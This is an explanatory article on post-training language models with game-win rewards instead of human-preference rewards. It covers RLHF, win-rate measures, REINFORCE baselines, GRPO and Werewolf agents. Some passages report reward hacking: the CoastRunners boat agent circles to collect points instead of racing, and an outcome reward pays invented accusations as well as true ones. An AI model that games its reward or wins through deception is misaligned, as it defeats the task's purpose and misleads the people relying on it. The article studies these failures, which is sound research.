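# Training language models on game outcomes: how win rates replace human preferences as the reward, and how this fails

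## How does rewarding wins differ from rewarding what people prefer?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It then writes fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers use a second phase, post-training, to move its behaviour towards what they want. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, the result receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more probable.

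In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in a given situation. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single answer to a user or a whole game of chess, and the reward is its numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models into chat assistants, the reward is a prediction of which answer people would prefer.

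A designer can keep most of the same training procedure but set the reward to +1 for a won game, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. An outcome reward like this one arrives once, at the end of an episode, and depends only on the result. Researchers have also trained language models on simulated sales pitches and election campaigns, which have winners too.

### How RLHF works

RLHF began as a way of learning to play games without seeing the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks while hiding the real reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip that showed better behaviour. A second neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary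 reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. Their results on the Atari games were mixed, using 5,500 comparisons.

The second network was meant to save money. An agent of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many to pay people to score. With a learned reward, the contractors had to judge less than 1% of that experience. The method also made it possible to train agents on tasks that have no score. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

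Atari was a good place to test learning a reward from human preferences because researchers could use the game's true score to find mistakes in the learned reward, an advantage that *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also points out. For example, when Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

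Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. The tasks were modest: continuing a passage in a given style, and summarising articles. For the style tasks 5,000 human comparisons were enough, and people then preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The reward had two parts:

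R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the score from the reward model, the network that predicts human choices. The fraction compares the probability of the answer under the policy in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. If an answer has become much more probable, its reward is reduced, and β sets the size of the reduction. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, preserves some variety, and keeps the writing coherent and on topic. They noted that without it, optimising a score for positive sentiment would produce incoherent text.

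General-purpose assistants came later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, whose three steps became the standard recipe:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
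3. Policy optimisation. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO raised the probability of high-scoring ones, with a KL penalty towards the model from step 1.

No person looks at the answers in the third step. Human judgement affects the policy only through the reward model, which reflects the judgement of a particular group, here about 40 contractors who agreed with one another 73% of the time.

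### What a game result replaces

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the same training sequence as InstructGPT, but the reward comes from the result of a game instead of a reward model. A program that enforces the rules determines which side won. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, on three games of hidden roles, including Werewolves, in which players talk, accuse one another and vote to find the werewolves among them. They first used supervised fine-tuning on turns from 292 games that stronger models had won, then reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model. Against Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model, Qwen3-4B won 33% of games before this training, 57% after supervised fine-tuning and 81% after reinforcement learning.

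The KL penalty is optional here. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a model on chess problems without the penalty, using a chess engine to check the answers. The model outperformed a much larger open model on several of their tests. One of the original reasons for the penalty is that a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. This doesn't apply when rules decide the reward, because a rules engine identifies the right winner of any game, however strange the play. Another reason, keeping the model's language coherent, still applies.

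Rewarding wins removes human judgment of the kinds of answers a model gives. InstructGPT's contractors followed written guidelines and considered things that a prompt leaves unsaid, such as whether an answer was truthful or might do harm. A game result reflects these qualities only when they affect who wins. If a true accusation and an invented one both get a werewolf voted out and the village wins, both earn the same reward.

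*Playpen* (2025), an environment in which language models play dialogue games, presents game rewards more favourably. A reward model scores how appropriate a response is, while game feedback also reflects whether the response helped to reach a goal. In games where success depends on a partner's understanding, such as the word-guessing game Taboo, rewarding success also gives the model some incentive to write intelligibly. That incentive does not extend to being honest or considerate.

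Rewarding wins also has advantages. A rules engine costs almost nothing per game and always gives the same verdict on the same game. He and colleagues chose one because the usual alternative for social tasks, a second language model acting as judge, is expensive, noisy and open to reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A correct verdict on who won prevents one form of reward hacking, exploiting a judge's mistakes, but winning may still be a poor measure of the task's purpose.

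People still make decisions when wins are the reward, but they make them mostly earlier, and each decision affects many of the model's answers. In the same experiment, the researchers picked hidden-role games because these best separated strong models from weak ones. They chose Gemma as the opponent, gave the policy one seat, filled its teammates' seats with frozen copies of the fine-tuned model, and penalized output that the game program could not read. They also decided when to stop, and the 81% comes from a version saved after 180 updates, although training ran to 240. The designers' values therefore enter through a handful of choices about the game, the opponents and the scoring, rather than through the thousands of small comparisons used in RLHF, and no later step checks the model's individual answers against what the designers intended.

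### Who or what decides the result

Outcome feedback can come from a rules engine, human opponents or partners, or an audience's choices. These sources differ in cost and in how much human judgement they reintroduce.

A rules engine is the cheapest source of reward, and it makes very large numbers of episodes possible. In each update of the Werewolves experiment, the policy played 36 starting positions eight times each. Over 180 updates, that comes to 51,840 complete games with four to six players.

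Human opponents and partners cannot play on that scale, the same difficulty that led to the reward model in 2017. Researchers therefore use other models as opponents and partners. No people took part in the games of He and colleagues, and *Playpen* also runs its games without them. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) uses a cooperative game. A speaker summarises a passage that the listener cannot see, the listener answers a question from the summary alone, and the speaker's reward reflects how accurate and complete that answer is. Nobody grades the summary as a piece of writing. Whether a policy trained with such a partner would do as well with people depends on how closely the partner's understanding resembles theirs, which the reward does not measure.

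When a text is written for an audience, it wins by being chosen. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the choices of a real audience. Advertisers at Meta often run several versions of an advertisement that differ only in their text, and the version that a larger share of its viewers clicked counts as the preferred one. The researchers used these pairs from past campaigns to train a reward model, and then trained a policy with PPO and a KL penalty. This is the usual RLHF pipeline, except that the preferences came from Facebook users' clicks instead of contractors' judgments. In a ten-week randomised test with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had the new model got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose model had only imitated good advertisements. The researchers call the click-through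 rate a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal of purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated the audience instead. The model being trained wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different personas, chose between them. Training then raised the probability of the version the majority chose and discarded the other. To see whether the simulated customers resembled real ones, the researchers showed people pairs of product descriptions. People picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, a small margin but unlikely to be chance. The check covered one model and only the sales task, so we don't know how real voters or social media users would react.

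When an audience decides who wins, the reward depends on human preferences again, and training resembles RLHF in many ways. But RLHF contractors are asked which response is better, under instructions that mention truth and harm, while customers decide only what to buy.

### Two meanings of "win rate"

Papers on language models use "win rate" for two quantities. A preference win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. For example, Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. A game win rate is the share of games that a model wins against a stated set of opponents, where the game's rules determine who wins.

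Win rates and preferences can move in opposite directions. In the hidden-role games, Qwen3-4B's win rate rose over 180 updates of reinforcement learning, while a language model judge's rating of how believable its play was fell from 6.5 out of 10 after supervised fine-tuning to 6.0. In El and Zou's experiments, winning and being preferred coincide because judges decide the contest by comparison.

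Preference rates and win rates both depend on the opponent. People preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On the three games it was trained on, Qwen3-4B won 81% of matches against Gemma, its training opponent, and 57% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played during training.

### Turning comparisons into ratings

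To use comparisons as a reward, a designer has to turn "this one beat that one" into a score for each item. RLHF does so with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a rating r and sets

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The sigmoid function turns any difference in ratings into a probability of winning. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change it. In RLHF, the competitors are answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model to shrink −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher.

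Chess players know the same formula as the Elo rating system, and Christiano and colleagues drew the comparison themselves. Elo's version reads

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. It differs from Bradley-Terry only in its units: multiplying an Elo rating by ln(10)/400 gives r. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 1.15 on the Bradley-Terry scale and to an expected score of about 76%.

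Elo ratings are now used for language models that play games, but they don't show why a model wins or loses. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports an Elo of 1525 for a small model trained on a board game and 1287 for the same model untrained. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives the trained model an expected score of roughly 80% against the untrained one. But the untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games by making illegal or unreadable moves, while the trained one forfeited none. Much of the difference may therefore come from learning to make valid moves. The ratings also depend on the order of the games.

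### Why win rate has a special standing

Developers score preference-trained models in many ways, including by average reward and by the share of known comparisons that a model ranks correctly. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that only win rate follows from the preference data. They set two requirements for any measure. First, for a fixed prompt, model answer and rival answer, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Second, it must weight cases by how often they occur. For example, if a model behaves like one policy 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of the first policy's score plus 70% of the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of rivals.

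These conditions leave little room. Any model, any set of prompts and any rival is a mixture of fixed cases. The first condition says how to score a fixed case and the second says how to add the cases up, so the measure has to be

the average, over prompts, the model's answers and the rival's answers, of h(P(the model's answer is preferred))

where h is some increasing function. If h leaves the probability as it is, this is the ordinary preference win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the test because it counts pairs of answers that the model might hardly ever write. Average reward passes only if people's preferences really follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and in that case RLHF is itself a form of win-rate optimisation, with h the log-odds and a KL penalty added.

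A preference win rate is defined against a particular comparison model, so it has no meaning unless that model is named. A game win rate is the same average, taken over starting positions instead of prompts, with a rules engine instead of a judge deciding who wins.

The argument concerns only what preference data alone can support. A developer who cares whether answers are true needs information that comparisons may not contain, which is why Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness and toxicity separately. A well-founded objective also does not ensure good results. When Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters by RLHF, its win rate fell well short of what the theory predicted, and replacing the learned reward model with the exact judge that had labelled the data did not help. Optimisation success predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective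 did.

### What a single rating cannot express

The Bradley-Terry formula relies on a strong assumption about how comparisons fit together. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5), so the formula predicts that the judge prefers A to C with probability 0.778, but a real judge's preferences may not follow this rule.

This can fail badly, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. Their ratings would have to satisfy r_rock > r_scissors > r_paper > r_rock, which is impossible. If every pair meets equally often, the best fit gives all three players the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning matches whose result is certain. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) uses this example and adds that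 the structure of the tournament affects the ratings. If rock meets scissors twice as often as the other pairs meet, the fit gives rock the highest rating and about a 60% chance of beating paper, even though rock always loses to paper.

Statisticians call such a cycle intransitive. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences can contain one when different qualities dominate different comparisons: one answer beats a second on accuracy but loses to a third on clarity, while the second beats the third on some other quality. Whether individuals really choose in cycles is an old dispute. Groups can do so even if no member does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers and three equally large groups of people. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, the last prefers C to B, and each is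 indifferent about the remaining pairs. Across the whole population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two times out of three.

A reward model has to give each of these answers one score. If the group that prefers B to A is slightly smaller than the others, A scores highest, and a policy that maximises reward will always answer A, even though nearly two thirds of people would rather have B. If that group grows slightly, the policy switches entirely to B. Munos and colleagues propose dropping the single score. Their preference model compares two answers at a time, and training becomes a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy gives the three answers in nearly equal proportions, much as a sensible rock-paper-scissors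 player mixes the three throws.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits preferences into a Bradley-Terry ranking and a separate cyclic part. With a small base model, adding the cyclic part improved the result on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 1.23%. This small gain suggests that a plain ranking already captures most of what the benchmark tests, but it is poor evidence about how often the preferences of a large and divided public are cyclic.

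## How does a win or a loss change the model?

Training on game results must turn one number per game into small adjustments to a language model's billions of parameters, the weights that determine what it writes. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, does this directly, and most newer methods refine it. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used REINFORCE to train small language models on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a simple negotiation over resources.

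### A game as a series of texts

Each turn begins with a written description of the position. The model writes its reasoning and then a move in a single response. A program extracts the move, updates the position and describes the new one to the other player. The same model plays both sides, which is called self-play, and the prompt specifies which player it is.

Each side's only reward comes at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or -1 for a loss. The reasoning a model writes before a move is not part of the next position, so it can affect the reward only through that move.

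### From a result to an adjustment

For one player's side of one game, REINFORCE changes the parameters by

Δθ = η × R × Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | s_t)

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for a small step size, and R for that player's result. At turn t the player saw position s_t and wrote response y_t. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) makes that response more probable. The parameters move in that direction after a win, in the opposite direction after a loss, and not at all after a draw. A decisive game of self-play adjusts the same model twice, making the winner's responses more probable and the loser's less probable.

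The formula contains only one R for the whole game, so if a player makes four good moves and one blunder and still wins, training reinforces the blunder as strongly as the good moves. Tokens within a response also get equal credit, whether they belong to a key insight or to an arithmetic mistake, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), Chenchen Zhang's survey of credit assignment, describes this equal treatment as a crude approximation that works for short episodes. Tic-tac-toe is short, with at most five moves per player. Longer tasks are harder, and Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up whose episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one wrong step at turn 3 makes such an episode fail, dozens of correct later steps receive the same penalty.

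### Why the signal is noisy

Giving every move in a game equal credit for the result is right on average, because good moves lead to wins more often than bad ones, but it takes many games for this difference to show. Suppose a model in some poker position bets half the time and checks half the time. Betting wins 60% of games, for an average result of +0.2 if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Checking wins 50%, for an average of 0, so training should make betting more common.

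The model computes the probability of betting from an internal score, and REINFORCE moves this score by half a step after each game. The score rises after a winning bet or a losing check, and falls after a losing bet or a winning check. On average, it rises by only one twentieth of a step per game. The random part of each adjustment is therefore about ten times the useful part, and it takes about 100 games through this position for the accumulated progress to match the accumulated noise. Real games add more noise, because the result also depends on the other moves, the cards, and an opponent that changes as the model does.

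Researchers reduce the noise by replacing R with the advantage, which is R minus a baseline, the result expected in advance. Subtracting a constant does not change the average adjustment. In the poker example, the model bets in half of the games. The gradient for the betting score is positive in those games and equally negative in the others, so any constant multiplied by it averages to zero. The same holds for every baseline that does not depend on the model's actions in that game.

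Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, worked out how much a good baseline helps. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to how surprising the result was, the noise rises in step with

σ² + (b − μ)²

where μ is the true expected result for that player, b is the baseline (its squared error, averaged if b varies), and σ² is the variance of the results around μ. The best baseline is the expected result itself. Even a perfect one leaves σ² in place, because it cannot predict who will win a particular game.

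### A separate baseline for each role

The two roles are unequal in many games. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, and the players in Kuhn Poker have different information when they act. A single baseline for both roles cannot account for this in self-play. The two players' rewards in each game are either +1 and -1 or both zero, so their average is always zero, and subtracting it leaves the rewards unchanged.

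Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each role in each game, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). After every game they update the average and subtract it from the result:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

The decay rate α, which they set to 0.95, determines how slowly the average forgets old results. Suppose that the first mover's average result is +0.2 and the second mover's is -0.2, as happens when the first mover wins 60% of games and nobody draws. The advantages are then:

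| Result | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|
| First mover wins | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Second mover wins | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Draw | −0.2 | +0.2 |

A win from the weaker role changes the model 1.5 times as much as a win from the stronger role. A draw now affects training too, counting as a mild failure for the first mover and a mild success for the second.

These figures use the baseline from before the game. The published algorithm adds the new result to the running average first, so a first mover's win raises the baseline from 0.2 to 0.24 and counts for 0.76 instead of 0.8. This order always shrinks the value by 5%, which has the same effect as a slightly smaller step size.

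*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses RAE to train social agents and justifies it partly by claiming that a shared baseline leads to biased gradients. This is wrong if "biased" has its usual meaning, because a baseline that ignores the player's actions leaves the average gradient unchanged. A shared baseline does make training noisier, and the effect is larger when the roles are more unequal. Without draws, the noise formula gives 1 for a baseline of zero and 1 − μ² for a correct baseline per role. In the example, RAE removes only 4% of the noise, but it would remove 64% if the first mover won 90% of games.

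### Thinking collapse

Liu and colleagues tested RAE by training a model without it, using plain REINFORCE. At first the model wrote about 2,000 characters of reasoning before each move. Between roughly 100 and 200 updates into training, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, and the model began to answer with only a move, such as "bet". The researchers call this "thinking collapse". With RAE, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

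Without RAE, the model also got worse at tasks other than the games. Its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With RAE, its general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%, and it learned to win games faster early on.

The size of the gradients suggests how the model got stuck. Without RAE, they spiked erratically and then dropped almost to zero after about 200 updates. With RAE, they stayed steady at around 0.1. A model that gives the same short answer with near certainty produces almost no gradient, because there are no alternative responses for training to reinforce. Training then can't restore the reasoning, even if reasoning would win more games.

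The reward did nothing to prevent this collapse. A hasty response that wins gets the same reward as a careful one, and Liu and colleagues trained without the KL penalty that RLHF uses to keep a model close to its original way of writing. They attribute the collapse to noisy gradients that push the model towards degenerate answers. The experiment supports their claim that RAE prevented it, but doesn't show why noise would remove the reasoning instead of scrambling it, or whether a KL penalty would have worked as well.

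### Comparing a group of attempts

Another way to obtain a baseline is to run the same task several times. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, normally trains a second network to predict the expected result. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is

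A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), leaving out the prediction network saves a lot of memory.

If the model wins two of eight games from the same starting position, rewards of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss have a mean of -0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Each win then has an advantage of +1.73 and each loss -0.58, so the two wins together have as much weight in the update as the six losses. Scoring wins as 1 and losses as 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

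GRPO then adjusts the probability of each token according to its advantage, with two safeguards. The first is clipping, which is taken from PPO. Once a token's probability has moved beyond a set ratio of its old value in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. Liu and colleagues set this limit at 20%. The second is a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted theirs from the reward, but *DeepSeekMath* adds it separately to the training objective, so the advantages depend only on the rewards.

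If all eight games in a group are wins, or all are losses, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a particular weakness of GRPO on tasks that are too easy or too hard. A model that wins half its games gets a uniform result in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, but a model that wins 5% of its games loses every game in 66% of groups. The model learns nothing from those groups, even though it has played every game in full. GRPO is therefore much more efficient when the opponent is of similar strength.

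Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare results more influence. One win in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, while a win in an evenly split group has an advantage of +1. This can be useful because a few successes on a hard problem can provide a strong training signal, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. But a single lucky win gains the same influence. The book also notes that developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than PPO, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

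If researchers using GRPO put both sides of each self-play game into one group, the mean result is zero. Without draws, the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages equal the raw results, as in REINFORCE without a baseline. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by grouping results by role, and also skips the division by the standard deviation.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as REINFORCE does, so it does not solve the problem of equal credit. Attempts at a mathematics problem at least all answer the same question, but eight games from one starting position may differ after the first move. Comparing their results shows which games went well, but does not compare two moves in the same later position.

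### A baseline for hundreds of games

RAE works best when a model plays a few games many times. Li and colleagues wanted to train on many more games, so they started with the three used by Liu and colleagues, had a language model write 26 new ones, and then varied the rules, sizes and written presentation to produce 336 variants. A training run visits most of these only a few times. If a running average starts at zero with a decay rate of 0.95, five results move it only about 23% of the way to the true average, and it takes 14 to get halfway, by which time the model may play differently.

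Their alternative, CRAB (corpus-regularised advantage baseline), combines two estimates of the expected result:

b = (K × batch mean + κ × prior) / (K + κ)

The batch mean comes from the K other games in the current batch that have the same rules, size and role. It excludes the game being evaluated so that the game's own result does not affect its baseline. Variants count as the same game if they differ only in how the program writes the board.

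The prior is a prediction from all earlier batches, made by a linear formula with a weight for each rule setting, size and role. If second movers have generally done badly on large boards, the formula predicts a poor result for the second mover in a large-board variant the model has never played. The number κ determines how much the prior counts. Li and colleagues set κ to 4. They play each selected variant five times, which makes K equal to 4, so the two estimates get equal weight.

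Suppose the other four games ended in three wins and a loss, for a mean of 0.5, and the prior is 0.1. The baseline is 0.3, so a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as -1.3. The baseline would move towards the batch mean if the batch had more games, and would equal the prior if there were no other games.

To check that mixing the estimates helps, Li and colleagues froze a partly trained model and had it play 1,500 games. The squared error was 0.240 for the batch mean, 0.129 for the prior and 0.096 for the mixture, while the variance of the game results was about 0.92. With these numbers, the noise formula gives CRAB's mixture about 12% less total noise than the batch mean and 3% less than the prior. The reductions are small because most of the noise comes from the uncertainty of individual games, which no baseline of this kind can remove.

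Yet across four models, training with CRAB led to average scores on 13 reasoning tests that were 0.5 to 2.2 points higher than training with RAE. With RAE, the smallest model scored worse than it had before self-play for most of the run. CRAB still beat RAE on all four models when Li and colleagues played each selected variant only once per batch, which leaves CRAB with only its prior. Sharing information across games therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

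The prior may not explain all of the improvement, because CRAB also subtracts half of a rough estimate of the current position's value. If the model wins, a move made from a losing position therefore receives a larger advantage than a move made from a winning position. The turns of a game no longer all receive the same advantage, although the reward still depends only on the final result.

CRAB also usually avoids GRPO's zero advantages when all the games in a group end alike, which happened in 4% to 13% of groups, because the prior usually differs from the shared result. But Li and colleagues caution that a nonzero advantage is not necessarily informative. If every available move leads to the same result, the adjustments average out to zero and only add noise. Small sets of games are prone to this as play improves. By the end of training on the original three games, 25% to 31% of games were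 draws, compared with 5% to 15% on the larger collection.

### Imitating the winners

A simpler method, filtered behaviour cloning, does not use advantages. Researchers collect many games, keep the successful ones and fine-tune the model to reproduce the winner's responses. In the first stage of their training, He and colleagues used this method.

Training only on winning games is close to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and no baseline, provided the model played the games itself. It makes every response in a winning game more probable, including the blunders. The model doesn't train on the losing games, so it may never learn that a particular move loses. Beating a weak opponent from the stronger role also counts as much as an upset.

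Imitating a stronger model's games can teach a smaller model moves that it would rarely find on its own. This makes imitation a useful start for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce what the model already sometimes does. But the recorded games do not change as the model improves, and they may not contain the positions that its own mistakes produce. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 25,000 winning games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself. This raised the smaller model's average reasoning scores by 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 when it trained by self-play.

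A model trained to imitate recorded games also copies their format. Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from their recorded games and fine-tuned models on the moves alone. On unrelated tests, the models then began almost every response with the answer, and the smallest model's average score fell from 45.5% to 28.8%. This resembles thinking collapse but has a simpler cause, since the training examples contained no reasoning.

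### Labelling single moves

Both wins and losses contain a mix of good and bad moves, especially in team games. In Werewolf, a villager can reason well and still lose because the other villagers vote badly. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels individual actions instead of whole games. Its nine-player version of Werewolf has three werewolves, three ordinary villagers and three villagers with special powers. The seer can learn whether a player is a werewolf, the witch can save one player and poison another, and the guard can protect a player each night.

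They began by fine-tuning models on general text and Werewolf material, including 331 games in which experienced players had written down their reasoning. The fine-tuned model then played many games with a varied set of other models. From these games, Ye and colleagues collected about 12,000 desirable and 8,000 unacceptable responses, using three kinds of test:

- Rules written for each role judged night actions and votes. Poisoning a werewolf from the second day onwards was desirable, while abstaining from a vote was unacceptable.
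- The vote that followed a speech judged the speech. A werewolf's speech was desirable if the werewolf survived the vote, and a seer's speech was unacceptable if more than half the villagers voted against the seer.
- A strong language model such as GPT-4o checked whether speeches contradicted the known facts of the game.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a label of desirable or unacceptable for each response. This suits games, where positions rarely repeat and researchers seldom have two responses to the same prompt. KTO measures how far training has changed a response's probability with the same log-ratio as the KL penalty, r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π_ref is the model before this stage. It compares r with z, the average KL divergence between the two models. The loss for a desirable response is λ_D × [1 − sigmoid(β(r − z))], which falls as the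 response becomes more probable. The loss for an unacceptable response is λ_U × [1 − sigmoid(β(z − r))], which falls as the response becomes less probable. The constant β sets how sharply the loss reacts. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so a response has little further effect once its probability has moved far in the right direction. Ye and colleagues set λ_D to 0.7 and λ_U to 1, which gives the two sets of labels nearly equal total weight despite their different sizes.

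The larger of the two models, with 72 billion parameters, won about 63% of its games against six other models. Each match was 100 games, and the model played each side half the time. Its average was 61% including an even score against itself. It won 58% of games against the same model before KTO. It also won 12 of 20 games against teams of experienced human players, too few games to show which side was stronger.

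One version of the smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, learned from the step-by-step labels. Another learned from labels that marked every action by a winning side as desirable and every action by a losing side as unacceptable. Against the same set of opponents, the first had an average win rate of 54.5% and the second 45.8%. The model with no KTO training averaged 49.6%, so labelling by result seems to have made it worse. Results can still help in Werewolf, since He and colleagues improved their model's win rate with a reward based on them. Their model played more than 50,000 new games, whereas KTO had a fixed set of 20,000 labels to average out the luck.

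Labelling single moves discards the final result and relies on the researchers' idea of good play. A seer who happens to pick a werewolf on the first night gets a desirable label for a lucky guess. The labels can also penalise sound strategy. The rules mark a night without a werewolf attack as unacceptable, but a player in one of the sample games that Ye and colleagues provide explains that werewolves might skip an attack to help one of them pose as the witch. A reward based on winning could reinforce that trick if it worked, while these labels discourage it even when it wins the game.

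## Can the model be told more than who won?

In a chess game where each side makes 40 moves, a model trained on results gets one number for all 40 of its moves. Suppose one move gives it a 52% chance of winning and the alternative gives it 50%. If the model plays each move in 1,250 games, the expected difference in win rate is only as large as the difference that luck alone typically produces (the standard error). The model needs several times as many games to learn reliably which move is better, and it has to learn about the other 39 moves from the same results. In team games, the result also depends on teammates' choices.

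Designers can add intermediate rewards during the game, which is called reward shaping. These rewards speed up learning if they lead towards a win, but a model may learn to collect them instead of winning.

### Intermediate rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of intermediate reward that avoids this danger. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, restates their result. The designer gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to a win. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

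F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it.

Adding up the extra rewards over an episode with states s_0, s_1, …, s_T shows why:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

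Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every finished game to zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. This term depends only on the starting position, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If finished games could have nonzero potentials, a model could gain reward by losing in a position with a high potential.

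### The boat that kept circling

Most bonuses do not cancel in this way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

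DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. OpenAI's researchers used the game's built-in score rather than designing this reward themselves, so a designer who adds no bonuses can still run into the problem.

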